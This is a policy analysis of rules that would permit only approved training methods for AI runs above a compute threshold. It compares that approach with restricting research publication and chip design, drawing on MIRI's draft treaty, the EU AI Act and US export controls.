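# Permitting only approved AI training methods above a compute threshold, instead of restricting research publication or chip development

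## What a compute limit controls, and what weakens it

Under an approved-method regime, AI developers may use only methods on an official list for their largest training runs. So far, such regimes exist only in proposals. They are meant to address a weakness in the more familiar compute limit, which caps or flags the computing power used to make an AI model. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and chipmakers keep making computing power cheaper, so a limit that holds back the most capable systems one year may hold back much less a few years later. Governments could respond by restricting what scientists publish about algorithms or which chips companies design. An approved list would leave publication and chip design unrestricted and instead limit the methods developers use in large runs.

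### Training and its stages

A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, a huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. To train the model, a computer runs data through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations used in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

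FLOP measure an amount of computation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an Nvidia data-center chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A thousand A100s would then need roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law. In practice they would take two or three times as long, because chips run well below their rated speed during training.

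Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training is the first and largest. For a language model, it means predicting the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. Post-training covers any later training that changes the parameters, such as fine-tuning on worked examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and scores for those answers guide the changes. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs, as happens when people use it. It also uses FLOP, sometimes a great deal, but doesn't change the parameters.

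Regulators who use a FLOP threshold have to decide which of these stages to count, and expert advice on this has changed. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and that the highest figure they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model, was about 14 percent. Yet they also cited estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A year later, in a study for the European Commission also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, recommended counting all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters. They wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, because developers were getting more out of long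 reasoning at inference and training data generated by other models.

### What capability depends on

Compute, data and algorithms are the three technical inputs to an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "algorithms" broadly, to cover both a model's architecture (how its parameters fit together) and its training procedures. Chips supply the compute, and their price and speed determine how much compute a given budget buys.

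The case for watching compute rests on scaling laws. As developers put more compute into training, the model's prediction error falls in a fairly regular way, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. Developers have acted on this by increasing training compute, which Heim and Koessler estimate has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

But the relationship between compute and capability holds for a given architecture and training procedure. A different procedure can produce a more capable model with the same compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its inventors developed it in 2017 with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had, so the gain came from the new design. Compute can also understate the abilities of specialized systems, some of which do impressive and possibly dangerous things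 in a narrow field with far less compute than a leading general-purpose model.

### Why regulators count FLOP

A rule triggered by a model's capabilities would target what governments care about, but it could apply only after the model exists, because nobody can test it earlier. By then the developer already has the model, its staff may be using it, and someone may copy or steal it. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests track risk better than FLOP does, but they rule them out as a first filter for this reason.

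FLOP, by contrast, is a figure that developers can estimate before they start. There are two common ways to do so, one from the hardware and one from the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they will run. The other starts from the size of the model and its data. For a standard language model, a widely used rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

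where a token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the two methods use different records, an outsider can compare the results, and Erben and colleagues list such agreement among the possible checks on what a developer declares.

In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or expecting to meet it. The rule relies on companies being able to foresee this, which they can because training a large model requires developers to set aside computing resources well in advance, according to guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

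Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute easy to detect and count, and that a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip. An algorithm is much harder to withhold because any number of people can use it at once and copying it costs almost nothing.

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which some rule applies, and the rule can be mild or severe. Heim and Koessler favor mild rules, which use the threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look and then use tests to decide what precautions the developer must take. They would allow precautions based on FLOP alone, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A ban above a certain level, or a restriction on methods, therefore relies more on the FLOP count than they think is generally justified. It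 also makes the count's main defect more serious, because a regulator can correct a poor filter later but cannot easily undo the training of a model that should not have been trained.

### How a fixed limit loses its force

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP to keep developers from reaching a level of capability that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP with current methods. If a research group then publishes a training method that gets the same result with half the compute, developers can reach that level with 10^25 FLOP, which the ban allows.

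Now suppose that new chips also halve the price of each operation. The table shows what each change does, separately and together.

| Situation | FLOP needed for level B | Cost of the run | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 × 10^25 | $80 million | No |
| Cheaper chips only | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | No |
| Better method only | 10^25 | $40 million | Yes |
| Both | 10^25 | $20 million | Yes |

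Better training methods raise the capability a developer can reach within the compute limit. Cheaper chips don't change that capability, but more organizations can afford to reach it. They also make the ban easier to break, because an illegal run takes less money and, if the chips are also faster, fewer machines, which are easier to hide.

If a training run uses F FLOP and its method is e times as efficient as the methods in use when the limit began, its effective compute, meaning the FLOP it would have needed with the old methods, is e × F. A law that caps F at L therefore caps effective compute at e × L, which doubles whenever e doubles. A regulator who could measure e might lower L as e rose. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw FLOP but much harder to measure. They also suggest that the limit might weaken gradually, which would give regulators time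 to adjust it. How much time depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate vary.

The EU's experience suggests that adjustment is slow even when the law provides for it. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and falls under extra duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, citing algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of July 27.

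The pressure in that case comes largely from growth in training runs. Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it singles out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and for that purpose it has to rise as the leading developers train with more compute. But a limit meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall as methods improve, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

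### Three places for a further rule

Besides changing the compute limit, a government can counter what weakens it by intervening in research on new methods, the chip industry, or large training runs.

Restrictions on research and publication would aim to keep e from rising, or at least to keep improvements from spreading. They address the source of the problem, but they have to control ideas, which Sastry and colleagues count among the hardest things in AI to control. The research is also small in scale and scattered. A researcher can often test a training method on a modest number of chips, in a project that doesn't look like frontier work from outside.

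Chips are a more promising target for enforcement. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits, so a government has few companies to monitor. Limits on what they may design or make would slow the fall in the price of compute, but would do little about better algorithms, which can run on chips people already own.

The remaining option is to let anyone discover and publish a method but restrict its use in large runs. Enforcement then happens where AI development is most visible, in data centers with thousands of chips. It is harder than enforcing a simple compute limit, because inspectors must establish not only how much arithmetic the chips did but also what it was for, which a FLOP count does not reveal.

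### The approved-method regime

An approved-method regime takes this last route. Training runs above a compute threshold may use only methods on an approved list. (A draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, published in 2025 calls its version the "AI Technique Whitelist.") Regulators must add a new method to the list before developers can use it in large runs, whereas a list of forbidden methods would leave every new method legal until regulators had noticed and assessed it.

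Such a regime can have two thresholds: a monitored one, above which a run needs approval and inspection, and a higher, strict one, above which runs are illegal whatever the method. In the example, suppose the strict threshold is the existing ban at 10^25 FLOP and the monitored threshold is 10^24. The research group still publishes its more efficient method, and other researchers test and improve it in small runs. But a company that wants to train at 10^25 FLOP has to use the older, listed methods, which need 2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach level B, more than the law allows. If the regulator later lists the new method, it can halve the strict threshold at the same time. The regulator therefore makes the trade-off deliberately, whereas under a FLOP limit alone, companies could have adopted the new method without any such decision.

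A compute limit restricts capability only to the extent that the list of approved methods keeps training efficiency from improving. Developers may still find gains that the list doesn't rule out, for instance by choosing better training data. New methods are also legal below the monitored threshold, so small runs become more capable as research continues. The list doesn't affect chip prices either. As chips get cheaper, more organizations can afford a run at the monitored threshold each year, and inspectors have more runs to check.

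The regime comes in two forms because of those gaps. In the substitute form, the approved list replaces limits on research and chips. In the combined form, a government also imposes some of those limits, despite their drawbacks, to slow the changes that the list does not stop. The substitute form is more attractive to anyone who values open science, but it relies more on the list.

### What present law requires

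Existing law uses compute thresholds to decide who owes certain duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the usual duties as reporting, capability evaluation and incident monitoring, and the EU AI Act fits that description. Under the Act's current articles, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers of models above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They must also document how they trained the models, but the articles leave the choice of training method to them. A lower level, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

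The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but did not change this approach. Technical standards might eventually cover training in more detail, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

American rules are similar in kind. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. State measures in California, New York and Illinois focus on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump,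 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal bills in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a rule on methods. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to observe limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models." Compute would presumably count as an input, but it is less clear whether training methods would. Most of the draft's provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

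## Restricting publication and chip development: what it takes and what it costs

The most detailed plan for restricting AI research and chip design is in MIRI's draft agreement, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) until people know how to do it safely. It defines ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

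The coalition would cap training runs and track AI chips, and Articles VIII and IX add restrictions on research. The AI Technique Whitelist has a supporting role, because an unlisted method in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research. The draft therefore uses the combined form.

### What the draft restricts

Article VIII applies to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

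- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the compute needed
- methods for training on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. A version of the treaty on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a more broadly worded *Article VIII*. It covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, however small, and adds approaches to AI other than machine learning as a fifth kind of restricted research.

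An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into "Controlled" and "Banned." Scientists could continue controlled work, but their governments would monitor it and let the division review it. Banned work would be illegal, as would funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this list broad so that nobody could escape the ban by splitting a project among countries. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

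The draft doesn't make clear how much research the ban would affect. The article itself covers only significant improvements, but the accompanying notes call for a ban on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable, including work on post-training and inference. Much ordinary machine learning research fits that description. Someone who tests a new training method on a small model often can't know whether it will save 2 percent of the compute in a large run or half of it. The division could also redraw the boundaries at any time, so a legal project might later become illegal.

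### Enforcement and the people it affects

Under Article IX, each country would put a domestic agency in charge of the restrictions. The agency would stay in touch with researchers whose work comes close to the restricted areas, tell them what the limits are, and penalize violations. It would also set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, since someone working on a permitted problem may find a better way to train general models.

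Other countries would want to check that the agency was doing its job. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighboring fields, and the researcher's own government could oversee the interview. The Research Controls division could monitor where such people work and keep American and Chinese auditors inside selected organizations, such as former AI labs and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and could claim asylum.

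Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Their estimates depend heavily on whom one counts.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief in the field |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors credited on six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
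| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Conference attendance |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies, rounded up |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of an online course |

The hardware figure greatly overstates how many people inspectors would need to monitor. It includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, most of whom have nothing to do with AI chips. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers. They also suggest monitoring chip companies instead of individuals, because a small group could hardly build a chip factory on its own.

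The figure of 5,000 may be too low. It is a good guide if progress comes mainly from large labs, but academics also publish training methods, and Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might take only a few people and ordinary hardware. A headcount also excludes research by AI systems. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, but they were describing much weaker models than today's. Interviews and employment records would reveal little about research that a model does.

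The draft combines penalties with incentives. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. They also think penalties may have to be severe and suggest that countries explore treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity.

### MIRI's case for restricting research

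Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea." They favor it here because better algorithms would weaken a limit that covers only compute.

One of Scher and colleagues' concerns is that training methods are steadily improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft requires monitoring of any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that would together have cost about $500,000 in 2025. To keep the same control over capability at that rate, governments would have to lower the limit to about five H100s after one year and fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

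Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Regulators can anticipate and adjust to a steady trend, but they might have little warning of another such jump. An approach to AI other than deep learning, the basis of today's models, might also need so little compute that limits on large clusters would not affect it.

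An approved list would keep a successor to the Transformer out of monitored runs until regulators added it. Developers could still use it in smaller runs, and regulators might never hear about a method that works well on a small cluster. The case for restricting research is therefore strongest for discoveries that would make small runs dangerous.

### Would a research ban require a police state?

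Writing in 2023 about an indefinite pause in AI development, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that governments could not stop progress in algorithms without policing speech. Chipmakers need factories, he noted, but better algorithms come mostly from small experiments and from ideas that researchers share online. Governments would need to monitor people around the world and punish them for what is ordinarily free speech. They would also have to make every country comply, even though one that refused might become immensely rich. Barnett compared this to the effort against tax havens, which persist although most governments want them gone. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

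Some of his critics point out that societies have held back technologies before without becoming police states. American regulators tightened the rules on nuclear power until companies started almost no new plants. Opposition from scientists and activists has kept research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, from getting very far. Innovation also tends to cluster in a few places that are hard to recreate elsewhere, so progress may slow once money and talent leave a field, even if nobody polices what people say. These examples show that ordinary institutions can hold back a technology for decades, but a training method, unlike a reactor, can be developed without a site or billions of dollars. Countries can also break formal bans, as the Soviet Union did when it kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them.

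Others think governments would give up on a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, a ban on research is more likely to fail than to lead to tyranny, but that is still a reason not to adopt one. Barnett had noted that readers could take his argument to be about either feasibility or harm.

Scher and colleagues expect less coercion to be necessary than Barnett does. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could begin by restricting publication and funding and trying to make the work socially unacceptable. They admit that parts of their plan, including tracking researchers, could help an authoritarian government. But they think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

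Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity in 2026, is fairly optimistic that governments could enforce a ban at home. They already outlaw some research on dangerous pathogens and chemical weapons, and a serious effort to enforce a law usually deters most people. He thinks the United States would find it much harder to verify that China had no secret, state-backed algorithms project. The surveillance needed for high confidence "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself," he writes, and much more so than monitoring chips. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute and tightening the limits as algorithms improve, but he doubts that this would work for decades.

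Much of the disagreement is about how long a ban has to last and how sure governments need to be that nobody is breaking it. A law that most people obey may be enough to slow research for five years, but a government that wanted to stop research for fifty would need to be nearly certain that no small group anywhere was continuing in secret. A government that already had a list of approved training methods could settle for slowing research, because that would give regulators more time to adjust their thresholds.

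### Secrecy, speech and American law

The United States has restricted technical knowledge before. Its most sweeping rule, which dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, covers information about making nuclear weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The rule works like an approved list, because such information is "born secret" and stays secret until officials decide to release it. This applies even if the person who creates the information has no connection to the government.

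Congress had an easier task in 1946 than it would have with AI. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the act continued the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The government already held those secrets, whereas knowledge of how to train AI is spread across companies, universities and public websites. The government has also seldom used the rule against private researchers. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, at first knew of only one case, a uranium enrichment process called SILEX, but issued a correction after an Energy Department official recalled at least one other, which involved a similar use of lasers.

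The rule came close to a constitutional test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources, but the government argued that the origin of the information didn't matter because it was "classified at birth," according to a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal. A federal judge temporarily barred publication. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the article came out. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment.

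Even if the rule is constitutional for hydrogen bombs, it would be hard to extend to algorithms. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. To block publication in advance, the government has to show something like a grave and irreparable danger. It might be able to show that for a bomb design, but a paper on how to make training 10 percent cheaper poses no such danger by itself, even if a hundred such papers together might. Putting the ban in a treaty would probably not help, because a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights.

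Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing or even using what they describe in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders for cryptography alone. No court tested the law against the First Amendment for at least its first 25 years. But the orders work only if inventors apply for patents, and many AI researchers post their methods online or keep them as trade secrets.

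Cryptography is probably the closest parallel to AI, since it too consists of mathematics and code that anyone can copy. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it. Scher and colleagues treat this as a precedent for containing research, though Americans remained free to use encryption within the country.

The controls also led to a long court fight. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, and the government told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995. A federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban on speech before it occurs). An appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, the government relaxed its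 rules, and the litigation ended without a final ruling on the issue. The controls had weakened the encryption in some American products for years, but strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

Current US export law would do little to stop researchers from publishing AI methods. It treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but generally exempts published research.

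An approved list avoids most of these difficulties because it does not restrict publication. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a better precedent for such a rule. Biologists there agreed on guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out certain dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, but did not restrict writing about them.

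### Controlling who gets chips

Existing chip controls mostly limit who may have advanced chips. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required exporters to get a license to sell these chips to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also covers companies headquartered in China that receive the chips in another country.

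The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both loosened and tightened its chip export controls during 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China. Officials used to deny license applications for these sales by default, and now decide case by case.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online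 stores. It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted, but exempts many American companies operating there.

The remote-access requirement has its own threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the largest cluster the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities.

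None of this prevents Nvidia or anyone else from designing a better chip. One part of the November rule makes it harder for designers based in certain countries to have advanced chips made, but it does not limit how good their designs may be. The rule also formally withdrew a January 2025 regulation, which BIS had never enforced, that would have placed export controls on the parameters of some AI models. In that respect, the United States has moved away from controlling information about AI while tightening its control of hardware.

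### Stopping the design of better chips

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would also restrict research into more efficient AI chip designs and better manufacturing. Factories could continue to make the chips as long as inspectors tracked each one from fabrication to installation, although the coalition could cap annual production.

Restricting chip development is meant to help with verification. A data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. If chips became ten times as efficient, a site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would draw about as much power as one with 1,000 does now.

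New ways of making chips could also undermine the agreement, because a simpler process might let someone outside today's few manufacturers make chips without the inspectors knowing. Scher and colleagues list better consumer hardware as another possible target for restrictions, since efficient training on ordinary devices would be very hard to monitor.

A freeze on chip design would burden the uses of AI that the draft is meant to protect. The coalition would let people keep running existing models, but hospitals and software companies would miss out on years of savings on hardware and electricity. Scientists who run simulations on the same chips would miss out on those savings too.

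Restrictions on manufacturing research would affect even more people, because some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce chips for smartphones. A technique for making smaller transistors improves both, so regulators would often have to choose between allowing an advance that helps AI and holding back phones and other electronics. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring chip production to have only small side effects, because inspectors can recognize current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. That may be true of finished chips, but inspectors can't use these features to separate manufacturing techniques that improve both kinds of chip.

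A government with an approved list would still have some reason to want slower chip development, because inspectors can enforce the list only on the training runs they can find. It could get part of the same benefit by tracking chips from the factory to the data center. Tracking would mainly burden manufacturers, sellers and large buyers, and engineers would remain free to design better chips.

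## Existing proposals for approved-method rules

Most proposals for international AI agreements limit the size of training runs or require approval for large ones, and let developers choose their own methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Four of them would require an authority to approve certain training runs in advance. The comparison has no category for rules on methods, although one of those four, the MIRI draft, contains such a rule.

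The rule takes up only a few lines of MIRI's long draft treaty. Article II defines the AI Technique Whitelist, and Article IV permits training runs above a certain size only if they use techniques on it. An international staff of experts, the Coalition Technical Body, would write and maintain the list. The United States and China, as the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, could each veto the body's decisions.

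### What counts as a method

Article II also defines "methods used to create frontier models" broadly. The term covers a model's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts its parameters, the tokenizer that splits text into fragments, and training algorithms such as those for reinforcement learning. It also covers how developers select or generate training data and how they divide the work among chips. The definition includes post-training methods but excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters. The draft gives the example of prompting, which means writing better instructions for a finished model.

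The MIRI draft does not connect this definition to the Whitelist, which it describes only as a list of "AI methods and techniques." If the list covers everything in the definition, a company would need approval for a new way of filtering web pages as well as for a new architecture. If "techniques" means only algorithms, developers could keep raising capability with better data without using an unlisted technique. The broader reading fits the purpose of the agreement better but would make the list very long.

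The definition of a training run is less ambiguous. It includes any process that optimizes a model's parameters, whether by the usual gradient-based methods or another kind of search, so a developer could not escape the rule by training in an unusual way. A developer also could not lower the FLOP count by choosing a different number format, because the MIRI draft counts either the operations a run performs or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

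### How a run gets approved

Before a company starts a run that needs approval, its government must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of who has seen what and safeguards against copying. If they do not get enough access, the body can refuse to approve the run.

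American and Chinese inspectors then go to the training facility and check that the code uses only techniques on the Whitelist. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it can begin, and either side can refuse or ask for changes. This applies in every member country, so a French company training a model in France would need American and Chinese approval.

Developers often adjust a run while it is under way, and the MIRI draft allows for this. The Coalition Technical Body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer would report each one it made. The body could monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities or behavior. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

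The version of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different Article IV, with the same thresholds but no Whitelist. Developers would still have to submit their code for an international agency to review. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the training run could go ahead, though the agency could extend its review as often as it liked.

An agency that can read the code could presumably object to a training method without a list of approved methods. But a list tells developers in advance which methods will pass, and it requires inspectors to refuse a new method if they are unsure about it.

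### Thresholds and exemptions

The draft sets three thresholds, which produce the following rules.

| Type of run | No approval needed | Approval and listed methods | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Post-training, including any further training of older models | Up to 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |

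Scher and colleagues set the monitored threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would take about a week to reach it. Models trained at this scale with 2025 methods had also appeared harmless. The same 16 chips would need two years to reach the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so an illegal run on unmonitored hardware is impractical, though not impossible.

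The strict threshold is lower than the compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI estimated that a training run at the strict threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not consider the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wanted a margin because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It also expected methods to improve during the year or two before an agreement could take effect.

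MIRI describes these figures as gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough even with the results of later illegal research. The Whitelist limits the first gamble to old methods. If developers could use new methods in monitored runs, governments would have to bet that those methods were also safe at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure.

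The lower limit for post-training is meant to address existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Anyone can download the parameters of many of them, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. Governments could still stop large modifications, so the draft treats any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. A developer who starts from such a model may already have something more capable than the agreement would let anyone build from scratch.

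The Coalition Technical Body could also grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exempt project might be allowed to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or might be presumed approved below that level. The MIRI draft does not extend these exemptions to the Whitelist. Read literally, it would let a medical company exceed the size limit but still require the company to use listed methods. That could be awkward for specialized models, which often have their own architectures.

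### Using the list to detect banned research

The Whitelist also helps enforce Article VIII's limits on research. MIRI expects that monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement, so inspectors who found a newer algorithm would have grounds to stop the run and investigate where the algorithm came from.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains how code review could expose a secret research group. Such a group could test ideas on a small hidden cluster, but it would need many more chips to train a powerful model, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. It might then try to pass off its new method as part of an ordinary training run. A code review could catch the method or discourage the group from trying. Scher catalogs 28 ways to verify limits on research and considers code review especially valuable. It would not stop a group with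 enough hidden chips to train the model in secret as well.

Scher proposes a looser test than the Whitelist. Reviewers would accept a method if people knew of it before the agreement or if it is irrelevant to frontier AI. A new technique for labeling medical scans might pass immediately, whereas under the MIRI draft's rule it would first have to be added to the list. The looser test is probably good enough for detecting banned research, since using a harmless new method is not evidence of such research. But reviewers would have to recognize which new methods are harmless.

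### If research stays legal

No published proposal appears to work out in detail how approved-method rules would replace restrictions on research and chip development, but the MIRI draft contains most of the necessary parts. A government could keep the draft's thresholds, reports, inspectors, Whitelist and chip tracking, and drop its restrictions on inventing or publishing better algorithms and designing better chips.

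An unlisted method would then no longer be evidence of an earlier offense, because its inventor might have legally published it and taught it to students. The only offense would be using it in a monitored run, so the list would have to be precise enough for a company to know in advance what it may do. A list used mainly to find clues can be vaguer, because investigators can look into doubtful cases before anyone faces a penalty.

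Without restrictions on research, the list would also have to exclude many more methods. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is right, and if the list itself did little to discourage research, a list used instead of a research ban would have to deal with 10 to 100 times as much research. The difference might be smaller, since companies have less reason to pay for methods they cannot use in their largest runs.

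Much of that research would take place below the monitored threshold, so it could continue without inspection. Scher cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of them took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP.

Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger runs to find out which discoveries matter. Under an approved list, a test run above 10^22 FLOP could use only listed methods. Replacing research restrictions with an approved list would therefore still slow some research, even though the list bans none of it, unless regulators made an exception for experiments.

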